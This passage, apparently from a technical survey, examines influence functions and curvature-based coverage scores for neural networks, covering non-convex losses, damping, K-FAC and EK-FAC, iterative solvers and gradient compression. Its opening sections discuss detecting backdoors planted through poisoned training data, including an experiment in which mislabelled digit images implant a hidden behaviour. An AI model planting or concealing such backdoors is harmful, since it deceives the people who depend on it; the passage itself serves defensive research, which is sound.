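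The method is slow because every input needs a forward pass through the model at every step of the random walk. With 1,000 steps on one H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for the two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the eight-billion-parameter one. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. These figures are averages over 939 inputs that shared one random walk. In the CIFAR-10 test, 250 steps did nearly as well as 1,750, so fewer steps may be enough. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all inputs with a fast detector and using this method to check the ones it flags.

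### Coverage by trusted data and by training data

An input that no trusted example explains may still be fully covered by the training data. The model learned a planted behaviour from training examples, and those examples determine its answer to a triggered input just as ordinary examples determine its other answers.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, look for planted behaviours by measuring how strongly training examples influence the model's output on each input. If an attacker can add only a few examples, each must have a large effect on the inputs it targets. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore flag inputs that have an unusual number of highly influential training examples, since a normal input should mostly have many weak ones. Keenan and colleagues instead flag an input when no trusted example explains the output.

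Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of the handwritten digit 0 labelled as aeroplanes. The networks always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, whereas networks trained without the added images classified them almost at random. The 150 images clearly determined the prediction, but classical influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as most influential, because the networks fitted the zeros so well that the zeros' losses, and hence their gradients, were tiny. Scaling every training gradient to length 1 corrected this, and the top five examples were then consistently zeros. Correlation has a similar effect in Keenan and colleagues' detector.

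We can adapt the earlier three-axis example to compare the two kinds of coverage. Suppose a hundred ordinary training examples lie one unit along the first axis, twenty examples that teach a hidden behaviour lie one unit along the second, and none lie along the third. The trusted set contains fifty examples, all on the first axis. The table gives the variance score at $\lambda=0.1$ computed from the training data, the same score computed from the trusted set, and the first-order correlation with the trusted examples.

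| Test input along | Variance score, training data | Variance score, trusted set | Correlation with trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis (ordinary) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Second axis (hidden behaviour) | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| Third axis (no data) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The training data firmly determine the prediction on the second axis and leave the prediction on the third axis open, but both predictions have zero correlation with the trusted set. Someone with only the trusted set therefore can't distinguish a behaviour learned from the training data from a guess that no data support. They would need the training data, or a score computed from those data, to tell the difference.

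A low correlation can also occur when nothing is wrong. If a model learned organic chemistry from its training data but the trusted set contains only conversation and arithmetic, good answers about chemistry may look anomalous. In the arithmetic test, the method flagged Bob's answers only because the trusted set contained Alice's and not Bob's. If the trusted set had contained Bob's answers instead, we would expect the method to flag Alice's correct sums.

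The method can also make the opposite error. For example, the network from the first section learned to recognise men by their glasses. If all the men in the trusted photographs also wear glasses and none of the women do, a new photograph of a woman with glasses should correlate strongly with the trusted photographs of men, because the network uses the glasses in both cases. The method would then report normal behaviour, even though the answer is wrong and the training data did not settle what it should be.

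## What the estimate means when the loss is not convex

The neural network scores in the last two sections describe how predictions change close to a model's trained parameters. The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, training has reached the minimum, the Hessian is invertible, and the examples' weights change only slightly. Neural networks violate most of these assumptions. Some violations are easy to remedy, but others limit what we can conclude from a coverage score.

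### Losses with corners

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, which has no second derivative at $s = 1$. Here $s$ measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. They used this loss to train a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of removing training images. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but computed influence from a smooth curve that closely follows the hinge. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the original loss was 0.95, and 0.91 with a curve that followed the hinge less closely.

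A coverage score would fail on the unsmoothed hinge loss because it would not depend on the training data. The hinge consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. The Hessian then contains only the contribution from the weight penalty, which is 0.01 in every direction in this experiment. The variance score of an input $x$ is therefore $100\lVert x\rVert^2$.

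Many networks also have corners because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and copy positive ones. These corners seem to matter less, since the usual training losses are curved as functions of the network's outputs. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found similar patterns of error in ReLU networks and in networks with smooth units.

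### One minimum among many

Contrary to a common belief, influence functions do not require a loss that is convex everywhere, as Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. If the Hessian at a minimum is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has exactly one minimum nearby, and that minimum moves at the rate given by the usual formula. The derivation in the first section used only the gradient and the curvature at the trained parameters, so it does not depend on the shape of the loss elsewhere.

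When the loss is not convex, the estimate applies only to the minimum that training reached. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which is also its prediction, and an average training loss of $(\theta^2-1)^2/8$. The loss has two minima, at $1$ and $-1$, each with a curvature of 1. Suppose also that one of a hundred training examples has a loss gradient of 1 at both minima. The formula predicts that deleting this example will raise the parameter by 0.01, from 1 to 1.01 or from −1 to −0.99, and both predictions are nearly exact.

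Suppose the loss has two minima that fit the training data equally well but give opposite answers at a test point. Training runs with different random seeds could end at different minima. A score based on the curvature at one minimum does not account for the other, so it could treat the prediction as firmly determined even though the training data are consistent with both answers.

### Flat directions and negative curvature

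The theorem requires an invertible Hessian, which networks rarely have. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, and some are negative, meaning the loss curves downwards in the corresponding directions. Grosse and colleagues note that when the Hessian is singular, the parameters' response to a change in an example's weight is not uniquely defined.

Damping can make every eigenvalue positive, but it may have to be large. In an image network that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the penalty on the weights was only about 0.0001. If we set $\lambda = 5.1$, a test gradient of length 1 has a variance score of 0.20 along a flat direction and 0.16 along a direction with curvature 1, so the score barely distinguishes a prediction that the data don't constrain from one that they do. Along the direction with curvature −5, the score is 10.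 The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so a much smaller $\lambda$ is enough.

Schioppa and colleagues recommend another remedy for singular Hessians. They hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and compute influence only in the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative. This makes the calculation stable, but it discards the part of the test gradient that local ensembles measure.

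### Stopping before the minimum

Researchers often stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, to save time or avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues. To measure the actual effect of removing an image on a test loss, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images separately and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. With damping of 0.01, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the loss was 0.86.

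In a larger network, continued training can change a prediction more than removing an example does. Basu and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and then trained it for two more passes over the same data. The loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on another. If they had removed a training image first, they could have mistaken these changes for its influence.

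The remaining assumption, that the example weights change only slightly, is less of a problem when we delete a single example from a large dataset. It still fails for isolated examples, as we saw in the regression formulas, and for large groups, which a later section covers. Deleting one of the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset changes its weight by $1/150$, and deleting one of the 60,000 images in MNIST changes its weight by $1/60{,}000$. The linear approximation improves as the change gets smaller, but the effect also becomes harder to measure.

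### The dispute over fragility

Basu and colleagues tested how well influence estimates, which had succeeded on Koh and Liang's small network, would work on other networks. They began with a network for classifying Iris flowers that was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They ranked the training examples by estimated influence and by actual effect, then compared the two rankings using the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also lowered it.

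They then tested larger networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), using the 40 most influential training images for each test image. The table gives some of the rank correlations. The rows above the last one cover networks ranging from the small one Koh and Liang used to the 50-layer ResNet-50.

| Network | Digits, highest-loss test image | Digits, median-loss test image | Digits, highest-loss, no weight decay | Photographs, highest-loss test image | Photographs, highest-loss, no weight decay |
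|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Weight decay made the influence estimates more accurate on the digits, but the estimates for three of the five networks tested on photographs were more accurate without it. On ImageNet, the correlations between estimated and actual influence were below 0.15 for both test images. For the small network, the estimates were also much less accurate for training images with lower influence than for those ranked highest. This matters for coverage because a well-supported prediction depends on many weak influences rather than a few strong ones.

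In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. But they computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the other layers fixed, the problem is close to a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so depth and width may matter less in their test than they do for a whole network. On the larger image datasets, the correlations fell sharply with model size, as Basu and colleagues had found.

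Epifano and colleagues also criticise how researchers measure accuracy. In their example, the rank correlation was about 0.85 for both an Iris network and a larger digit network, although the predicted changes matched the actual ones well only for the Iris network. The criticism is fair, but here the flaw makes influence functions look more accurate than they are, so it doesn't explain the low correlations elsewhere.

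Their objection to the retraining procedure is more serious. Like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues removed an example and continued training from the existing parameters. They had checked that this gave similar results to training from scratch. When Epifano and colleagues continued training the digit network this way, the test loss jumped, which suggests that the parameters were leaving the original minimum. They conclude that the evaluations are flawed, but acknowledge that they can't say exactly where or why the procedure fails. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) also notes that some of the reported failures may depend on how researchers ran the evaluation.

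### Where the gap from retraining comes from

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each assumption contributes to the difference between influence and retraining. They start with a network retrained from its original random initialization without one example, and turn it into the influence estimate in five steps:

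1. Start retraining from the trained parameters instead of the original initialization.
2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which is what damping amounts to.
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimize, so that further training has no effect unless an example's weight changes.
4. Replace the network and the loss with simple approximations around the trained parameters, a straight line for the network and a quadratic for the loss.
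5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, because an exact solution is too expensive.

After each step, they measured how much the network's outputs on the training data had changed. The table's rows use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | 1. Starting point | 2. Damping | 3. Unfinished training | 4. Linearization | 5. Approximate solution |
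|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, strength of concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

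The first three steps account for most of the gap in every network. Bae and colleagues call them gaps rather than errors because each one changes the quantity being estimated. Only the last two steps are errors in the calculation, and they are small, though larger for the transformer.

Longer training reduces the non-convergence gap, greater width reduces the linearization error, and stronger weight decay reduces all five gaps. Stronger damping reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap, so it makes the calculation more accurate while making the quantity calculated less like the result of actual retraining. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth.

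### What the damped estimate computes

The result of the first three steps is the *proximal Bregman response function*. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. If example $z$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the response is the set of parameters that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,f(x_i,\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

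The first term penalizes changes in the network's outputs on the training data. It uses the *Bregman divergence*, which is the training loss minus its straight-line approximation at the current output:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

For half the squared error, this is $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, which does not depend on the label. The first term therefore compares the new output with the old one rather than with the correct answer. The second term raises or lowers the loss on the example of interest, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values.

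When $\epsilon = 0$, the parameters $\theta^s$ minimize this expression even if they don't minimize the training loss, because the first and third terms are both zero there and can't be negative. We can therefore repeat the derivation from the first section without assuming that training has converged. The curvature of the first term at $\theta^s$ is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, since the term's slope with respect to the outputs is zero and the curvature of the network itself contributes nothing. The parameters thus respond at the rate

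$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

This is the damped influence formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasises that the formula gives the exact influence for this new objective rather than an approximate influence for the old one. It describes how a prediction would change if we raised or lowered the loss on one example while keeping the other training outputs and the parameters nearly unchanged.

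Bae and colleagues tested this by deleting twenty random digit images, one at a time, from the training data of several networks. The table gives the correlations between the estimated changes in test loss and the changes under three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
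| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These correlations with retraining are lower than many that Basu and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because they used the most influential examples rather than random ones. Random examples tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

One could object that Bae and colleagues chose a target that the method was bound to match, so a close match shows that the calculation is accurate but not that the result is useful. They reply that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on exact retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the proximal Bregman version as a remedy. The new target is relevant to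 coverage because if a prediction can change while the training outputs stay nearly fixed, the data don't determine that prediction.

### How long the predictions hold

Even if we fix the random seed and the order of the training data, a small change in one example's weight can eventually lead to a very different network. To see why, consider one direction in parameter space with a constant curvature $h$, and let $\delta_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with the example's weight. If the example's gradient in this direction is $g$ and the step size is $\eta$, each step of gradient descent gives

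$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,\delta_t - \eta g.$$

If $h$ is positive and the steps are small, $\delta_t$ settles at $-g/h$, the value in the influence formula. If $h$ is zero, $\delta_t$ grows steadily as long as the example pulls in that direction. If $h$ is negative, $\delta_t$ grows exponentially. With a step size of 0.01 and the curvature of −5 mentioned above, it grows by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in a hundred steps.

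Schioppa and colleagues derived the general version of this recursion and bounded the divergence by a quantity that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. They also point out that TracIn, an alternative to influence functions that adds up gradient products computed at different points in training, leaves out how one step affects the next.

The divergence was exponential in practice too, both for BERT, a language model they trained to classify sentiment, and for an image network. To test how this affected influence estimates, they slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training, and compared the resulting changes in loss on 16 test examples with the predicted ones. They repeated this nine times with the training data in the same order. For BERT, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was high after a few steps but soon fell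 to around zero. For the image network, it was never as high and declined steadily.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that comparing them with full retraining is a mistake. They also used these short-term predictions to correct errors. When BERT misclassified a sentence, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, relabelled them with that sentence's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. This worked much more often than relabelling random examples of the same class. On photographs, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

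A list of influential examples can identify data that support the network's current prediction, meaning that further training on altered versions of those examples soon changes the prediction. But we can't infer from the list that the network would have given a different answer if those examples had never been in the training set.

### Influence at different stages of training

The influence of an example also depends on when in training we measure it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. In the first stage, giving more weight to the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, giving more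 weight to the dog made it harder to learn about the sparrow.

The researchers measured influence with the sampling method from the previous section and checked the pattern by retraining without individual examples. They also found that removing examples for only a short period had the largest effect when estimated influence peaked.

Their explanation for the peaks uses the covariance between losses. Suppose the parameters could plausibly be in either of two regions, with probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, and the average losses on two examples differ between the regions by $a$ and $b$. Moving between regions then adds

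$$\pi(1-\pi)\,a\,b$$

to the covariance. This is largest when the two regions are equally likely, as we would expect midway through a transition. It can also change the sign of the influence if $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes idealized Bayesian learning, and that its link to ordinary training remains an open problem.

They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models whose copies were saved throughout training. The average influence between tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to change after about 128 training steps, strengthened until about step 30,000, and then weakened. Opening and closing brackets and similar marks helped the model predict one another very early in training but later had the opposite effect.

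A model can therefore learn something essential from an example that has little or even harmful influence on the finished model. A user who finds no influential example for an answer can't conclude that the training data lacked the relevant information.

### Retraining as a random draw

Most training runs begin with random parameters and process the data in random order, so retraining on exactly the same data usually gives a different network. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should account for this variation. In their framework, a training set determines a distribution of outputs for each test point, and the influence of a training example is the change in that distribution when we remove the example. We can measure the change in the mean, the variance, or the whole distribution.

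Suppose each training run of the earlier model, which has minima at 1 and −1, is equally likely to end at either. The predictions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Deleting the example moves both minima up by 0.01, so the mean rises by 0.01. If we retrain once with the example and once without it, the predictions will differ by about 2 half of the time because the runs ended at different minima, not because of the example. To estimate the change in the mean with a standard error of 0.005, we would need about 80,000 training runs with the example and as many without it.

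Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy, and argue that its poor agreement with influence functions needn't mean influence functions are wrong. They found that common attribution methods could approximate the distribution after removing one example. This helps explain the low correlations on large datasets, but it doesn't remove the gap due to damping or the divergence during further training.

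Changes in variance are especially relevant to coverage. In a simulated regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared two neighbouring training points. Removing one shifted the average prediction at the test point the most. Removing the other shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. The second point had kept the prediction more consistent between runs, and a ranking by average effect would have put it too low. They also used influence functions to choose handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variance of a network's output, and retraining confirmed that it did.

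They then prove that the influence formula can arise without a convex loss. They track how each step of a training run responds to an example's weight, as in the recursion above, but with randomly chosen batches of data. Suppose that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that training converges quickly enough to a local minimum, that the example's gradient there has no component along flat directions, and that some further technical conditions hold. The response then converges to the influence formula plus a component along the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. If training instead ends at a saddle point, where the loss still curves downwards in some direction, they expect the response to grow without limit.

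On the concrete-strength data, the correlation between the tracked response and the influence formula reached about 0.9 late in training. The test gradients were close to zero in the flat directions, so the flat component made little difference. Mlodozeniec and colleagues infer that neglecting this component doesn't seem to be a substantial concern in practice. But a poorly covered test point is one whose gradient has a large flat component, so the result may not hold for the inputs that matter most here.

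A second theorem treats training as a random draw of parameters, with lower losses more probable, and considers the limit in which only the lowest loss remains possible. If the example has the same loss at every global minimum, shifting each trained network by its own influence estimate gives the best approximation, to leading order, to the distribution of networks trained without the example.

That assumption excludes cases where deleting an example changes which minimum training reaches. Suppose that deleting an example in the model with two minima also makes 5% of training runs end at −1 instead of 1. This change lowers the average prediction by 0.1, while the shift in the minima raises it by only 0.01. An influence estimate at either minimum would miss the drop of 0.1.

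### Which claims about coverage survive

A claim that a prediction is sensitive to small changes near the trained parameters survives the loss of convexity. We can make this precise with the Gauss–Newton matrix, using summed losses as in the regression section. Let a small shift $\delta$ in the parameters have the cost

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(G+\lambda I)\,\delta,$$

which is approximately the total change in the training outputs, measured by the Bregman divergence, plus the damping penalty. If the cost can't exceed $c$, the prediction can move by at most $\sqrt{2cv}$, where $v$ is the variance score. The regression example with three axes had variance scores of 0.01, 0.91 and 10. With $c = 0.005$, those predictions can move by at most 0.01, 0.10 and 0.32.

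A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If the score is high and the linear approximation holds, a nearby model gives almost the same outputs on the training data but a different one on the test point, so the data don't firmly determine the prediction. A low score rules out such a model only nearby, not at a distant minimum that fits the data equally well, like the one at −1.

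The earlier tests of local ensembles suggest that local scores capture much of the disagreement between training runs but not all of it. A user with enough compute for several training runs can check a low score by comparing the networks' predictions.

Influence estimates support weaker claims about retraining when the loss is not convex. For a logistic regression with weight decay, we can read an influence of 0.1 as a forecast of the effect of deleting the example and retraining. For a deep network, it describes how the current model would respond to a small change in the example's training weight. The estimate can therefore identify examples that support the prediction now, but the network might have learned the same answer without them.

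## Approximating curvature in large models

The influence formula and most of the coverage scores need the inverse of a curvature matrix, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. The Hessian block for those weights has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, which would take up over a petabyte at four bytes each. Inverting the block would be even harder than storing it, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights.

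Researchers therefore use approximations that take less compute. For measuring coverage, how an approximation handles flat directions matters most. If it assigns curvature to a direction that the training data do not constrain, an uncovered test point will look covered.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix

We can split the Hessian into two parts. Let $u_i$ be the network's outputs on training example $i$, $J_i$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $B_i$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

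$$H = \frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top B_i J_i \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_{ik}}\,\nabla^2 u_{ik}.$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the first sum without the second, which contains the curvature of the network itself and can be positive or negative. The second sum vanishes if every training output minimizes its own loss. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured the second sum in small networks and found that it shrank during training and grew with depth.

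Replacing the Hessian $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ does little harm to a coverage score. With squared error, a direction has zero curvature under $G$ exactly when a small step along it leaves every training output unchanged to first order, which means the training data don't constrain that direction. But $G$ has as many entries as $H$, so storing it takes as much memory.

### Treating each layer separately

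The *block-diagonal* approximation keeps the curvature within each layer and sets the curvature between layers to zero, so each layer's block can be inverted separately. It ignores how a change in one layer can cancel a change in another.

Such cancellations are flat directions, as in the model from the first section, whose two features were always equal in training. The full curvature matrix for that model is a two-by-two matrix of ones. If the two weights belonged to different blocks, the block-diagonal version would keep only the ones on the diagonal. The table gives the variance scores with damping of 0.01.

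| Test input | Do the data determine the prediction? | Score, full matrix | Score, block-diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | Yes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| $(1,0)$ | No | 50.2 | 1.0 |

The approximation removes the flat direction and reverses the ranking. Real layers interact less neatly, but Hong and colleagues found that the curvature between layers grew strongly with depth.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

One layer's block is still far too large, so *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC) breaks it into two small matrices. Let $a$ be the layer's input on one example and $s$ the derivative of the prediction with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is $s_i a_j$. K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages:

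$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big],$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the layer above, the two factors have 33.6 million entries in all, or about 134 megabytes.

The approximation is exact if $a$ and $s$ are statistically independent. Otherwise it discards information about which inputs occurred together with which output derivatives. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. In 60% of training examples, only input 1 is active and only output 1 affects the prediction. In the other 40%, the same is true of input 2 and output 2. All active values equal 1. The weights from input 1 to output 2 and from input 2 to output 1 never affect a training prediction, so the data do not constrain them.

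| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC curvature | True variance score | K-FAC variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 100 | 4.0 |

(The scores are for a test gradient of length 1 on that weight alone, with damping of 0.01.)

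K-FAC gives the two undetermined weights better scores than one of the determined weights. It scores a new combination of familiar parts as though the combination were familiar too. This is a serious weakness in a measure of coverage, because the photographs that broke the link between men and glasses were also new combinations of familiar parts.

*Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC* (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared component of the training gradients. This requires another pass over the data and storing one extra number per weight. EK-FAC gives the exact answer in the example above.

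EK-FAC fails when K-FAC's eigenvectors are wrong. Suppose $a$ and $s$ both equal $(2,1)$ in half of the examples and $(2,-1)$ in the rest. The true curvatures are 17, 8, 0 and 0, but EK-FAC's are 16, 4, 4 and 1, so it misses both flat directions. A similar problem can arise at full scale. If a model has one output and 4,096 training examples, at most 4,096 of the 16.8 million directions in our layer have any Gauss–Newton curvature. Yet both of K-FAC's factors can have full rank, and K-FAC then assigns some curvature to every direction.

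EK-FAC made influence calculations possible for large language models. Grosse and colleagues, who used it in the study described earlier, found its estimates competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation. The largest earlier application of influence functions was to vision models with 300 million parameters.

### Solving for one test point at a time

Iterative solvers avoid breaking up the matrix. To find $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ for a test gradient $g$, they start with a guess $r_0$ and repeat

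$$r_{k+1} = r_k - \alpha\,(G+\lambda I)\,r_k + \alpha\,g,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each step needs only the product of $G$ with a vector, usually estimated from a small batch of data. LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used, averages several such runs. With enough steps, the method converges to the exact answer, but that can take thousands of steps for every test point.

Flat directions converge last. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, the starting guess is zero, and we stop after 1,000 steps. Along a direction with curvature 1, the answer is correct to within 0.01%. Along a completely flat direction, the answer should be 10,000 but is only 10, and reaching 90% of the correct value would take about 2.3 million steps.

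Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after $J$ steps acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. In our example that is 0.1, a thousand times the damping $\lambda$ we chose, so reporting only $\lambda$ would greatly understate the damping in the result.

ASTRA uses EK-FAC's curvature estimates to rescale each step, so the solver moves further in flatter directions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

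Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA in large models. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exact and that only its eigenvalues can be wrong. Hong and colleagues compared EK-FAC's eigenvectors with the true ones and found that they matched less well in deeper networks.

### Compressing the gradients

Other methods shrink the gradients before computing any curvature. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to get a short list of numbers $\phi = P^\top\nabla f$, where $f$ is the log-odds of the correct answer. It then treats the network as a linear model with $\phi$ as its features. If $\Phi$ contains the features of all the training examples, the score of example $d$ for test point $q$ is

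$$(1-p_d)\;\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer on $d$. Apart from the factor $1-p_d$, this is the residual-free influence from linear regression.

TrackStar compresses each layer's gradient separately. It multiplies the compressed gradient $\phi$ by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training data, and scales the result to length 1. The score is the dot product of the scaled training and test gradients. Scaling stops examples with unusually long gradients from dominating the list, but it also removes the test gradient's length, which is evidence about coverage. The square of that length is $\phi_q^\top R^{-1}\phi_q$, a variance score. TrackStar therefore ranks training examples but doesn't show how firmly the data determine the prediction.

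These methods can compress gradients severely. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to models with 129.9 million trainable parameters. Its version of TrackStar kept 126,976 numbers per gradient, or about 0.1%, and its smaller version of TRAK kept 4,000.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, worked out when compression preserves influence. Without damping, the compressed gradient needs at least as many numbers as there are directions with curvature, which in a large network is often close to the number of training examples. With damping, the requirement depends on the *effective dimension*

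$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda},$$

which counts a direction fully if its curvature is far above $\lambda$ and hardly at all if it is far below. In the three-axis example from the regression section, with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0, the effective dimension is 1.9 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 1.0 at $\lambda=10$. Heavier damping makes compression easier because it makes the thinly covered second axis count for less.

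These guarantees apply to test gradients with no component in completely flat directions. Hu and colleagues show that a flat component adds nothing to the true influence of any training example, but after compression it can add a spurious amount, which they call *leakage*. Suppose we compress the three axes to two numbers by keeping the first and combining the other two as $(x_2+x_3)/\sqrt2$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the lone training example on the second axis then appears to have an influence of 0.83 on a test point on the third axis, although its true influence is zero. That test point's variance score falls from 10 to 0.83, the same as for a test point on the second axis.

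A random matrix with many columns rarely merges directions so completely. But Hu and colleagues' bound on leakage shrinks only with the square root of the compressed size, so halving the bound requires four times as many numbers. The bound also grows as damping decreases, so the light damping that makes flat directions stand out also allows more leakage.

### Leaving out curvature

The method that requires the least compute ignores curvature and takes the dot product of the training and test gradients. *Steering by Influence* notes that the influence formula approaches this product, up to a constant factor, as damping increases. If damping is too heavy, the full influence calculation therefore uses more compute to produce effectively the same result, with no visible sign of failure.

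*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports influence estimates for a vision-language model with about 600 million parameters. Estimates from the raw Hessian changed depending on whether the solver ran for 10, 40 or 160 steps. A curvature matrix built from the gradients of 32 examples gave stable estimates, but mainly because the damping determined the result in most directions. Although the solver was accurate, the matrix contained almost no information about how firmly the data constrain the model.

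*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is typical of fine-tuned language models. According to its theorem, if the Hessian has curvature in few directions relative to its size, then $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, with an error of about $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$. But that error is small compared with $1/\lambda$ only if the damping is much larger than the greatest curvature, however few directions are curved. With a curvature of 100 and damping of 0.1, the inverse along that direction is about 0.01, whereas the approximation gives 10. The training gradients lie mainly in the curved directions, so these directions can matter a great deal even if they are a tiny fraction of the total.

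### The linear datamodeling score

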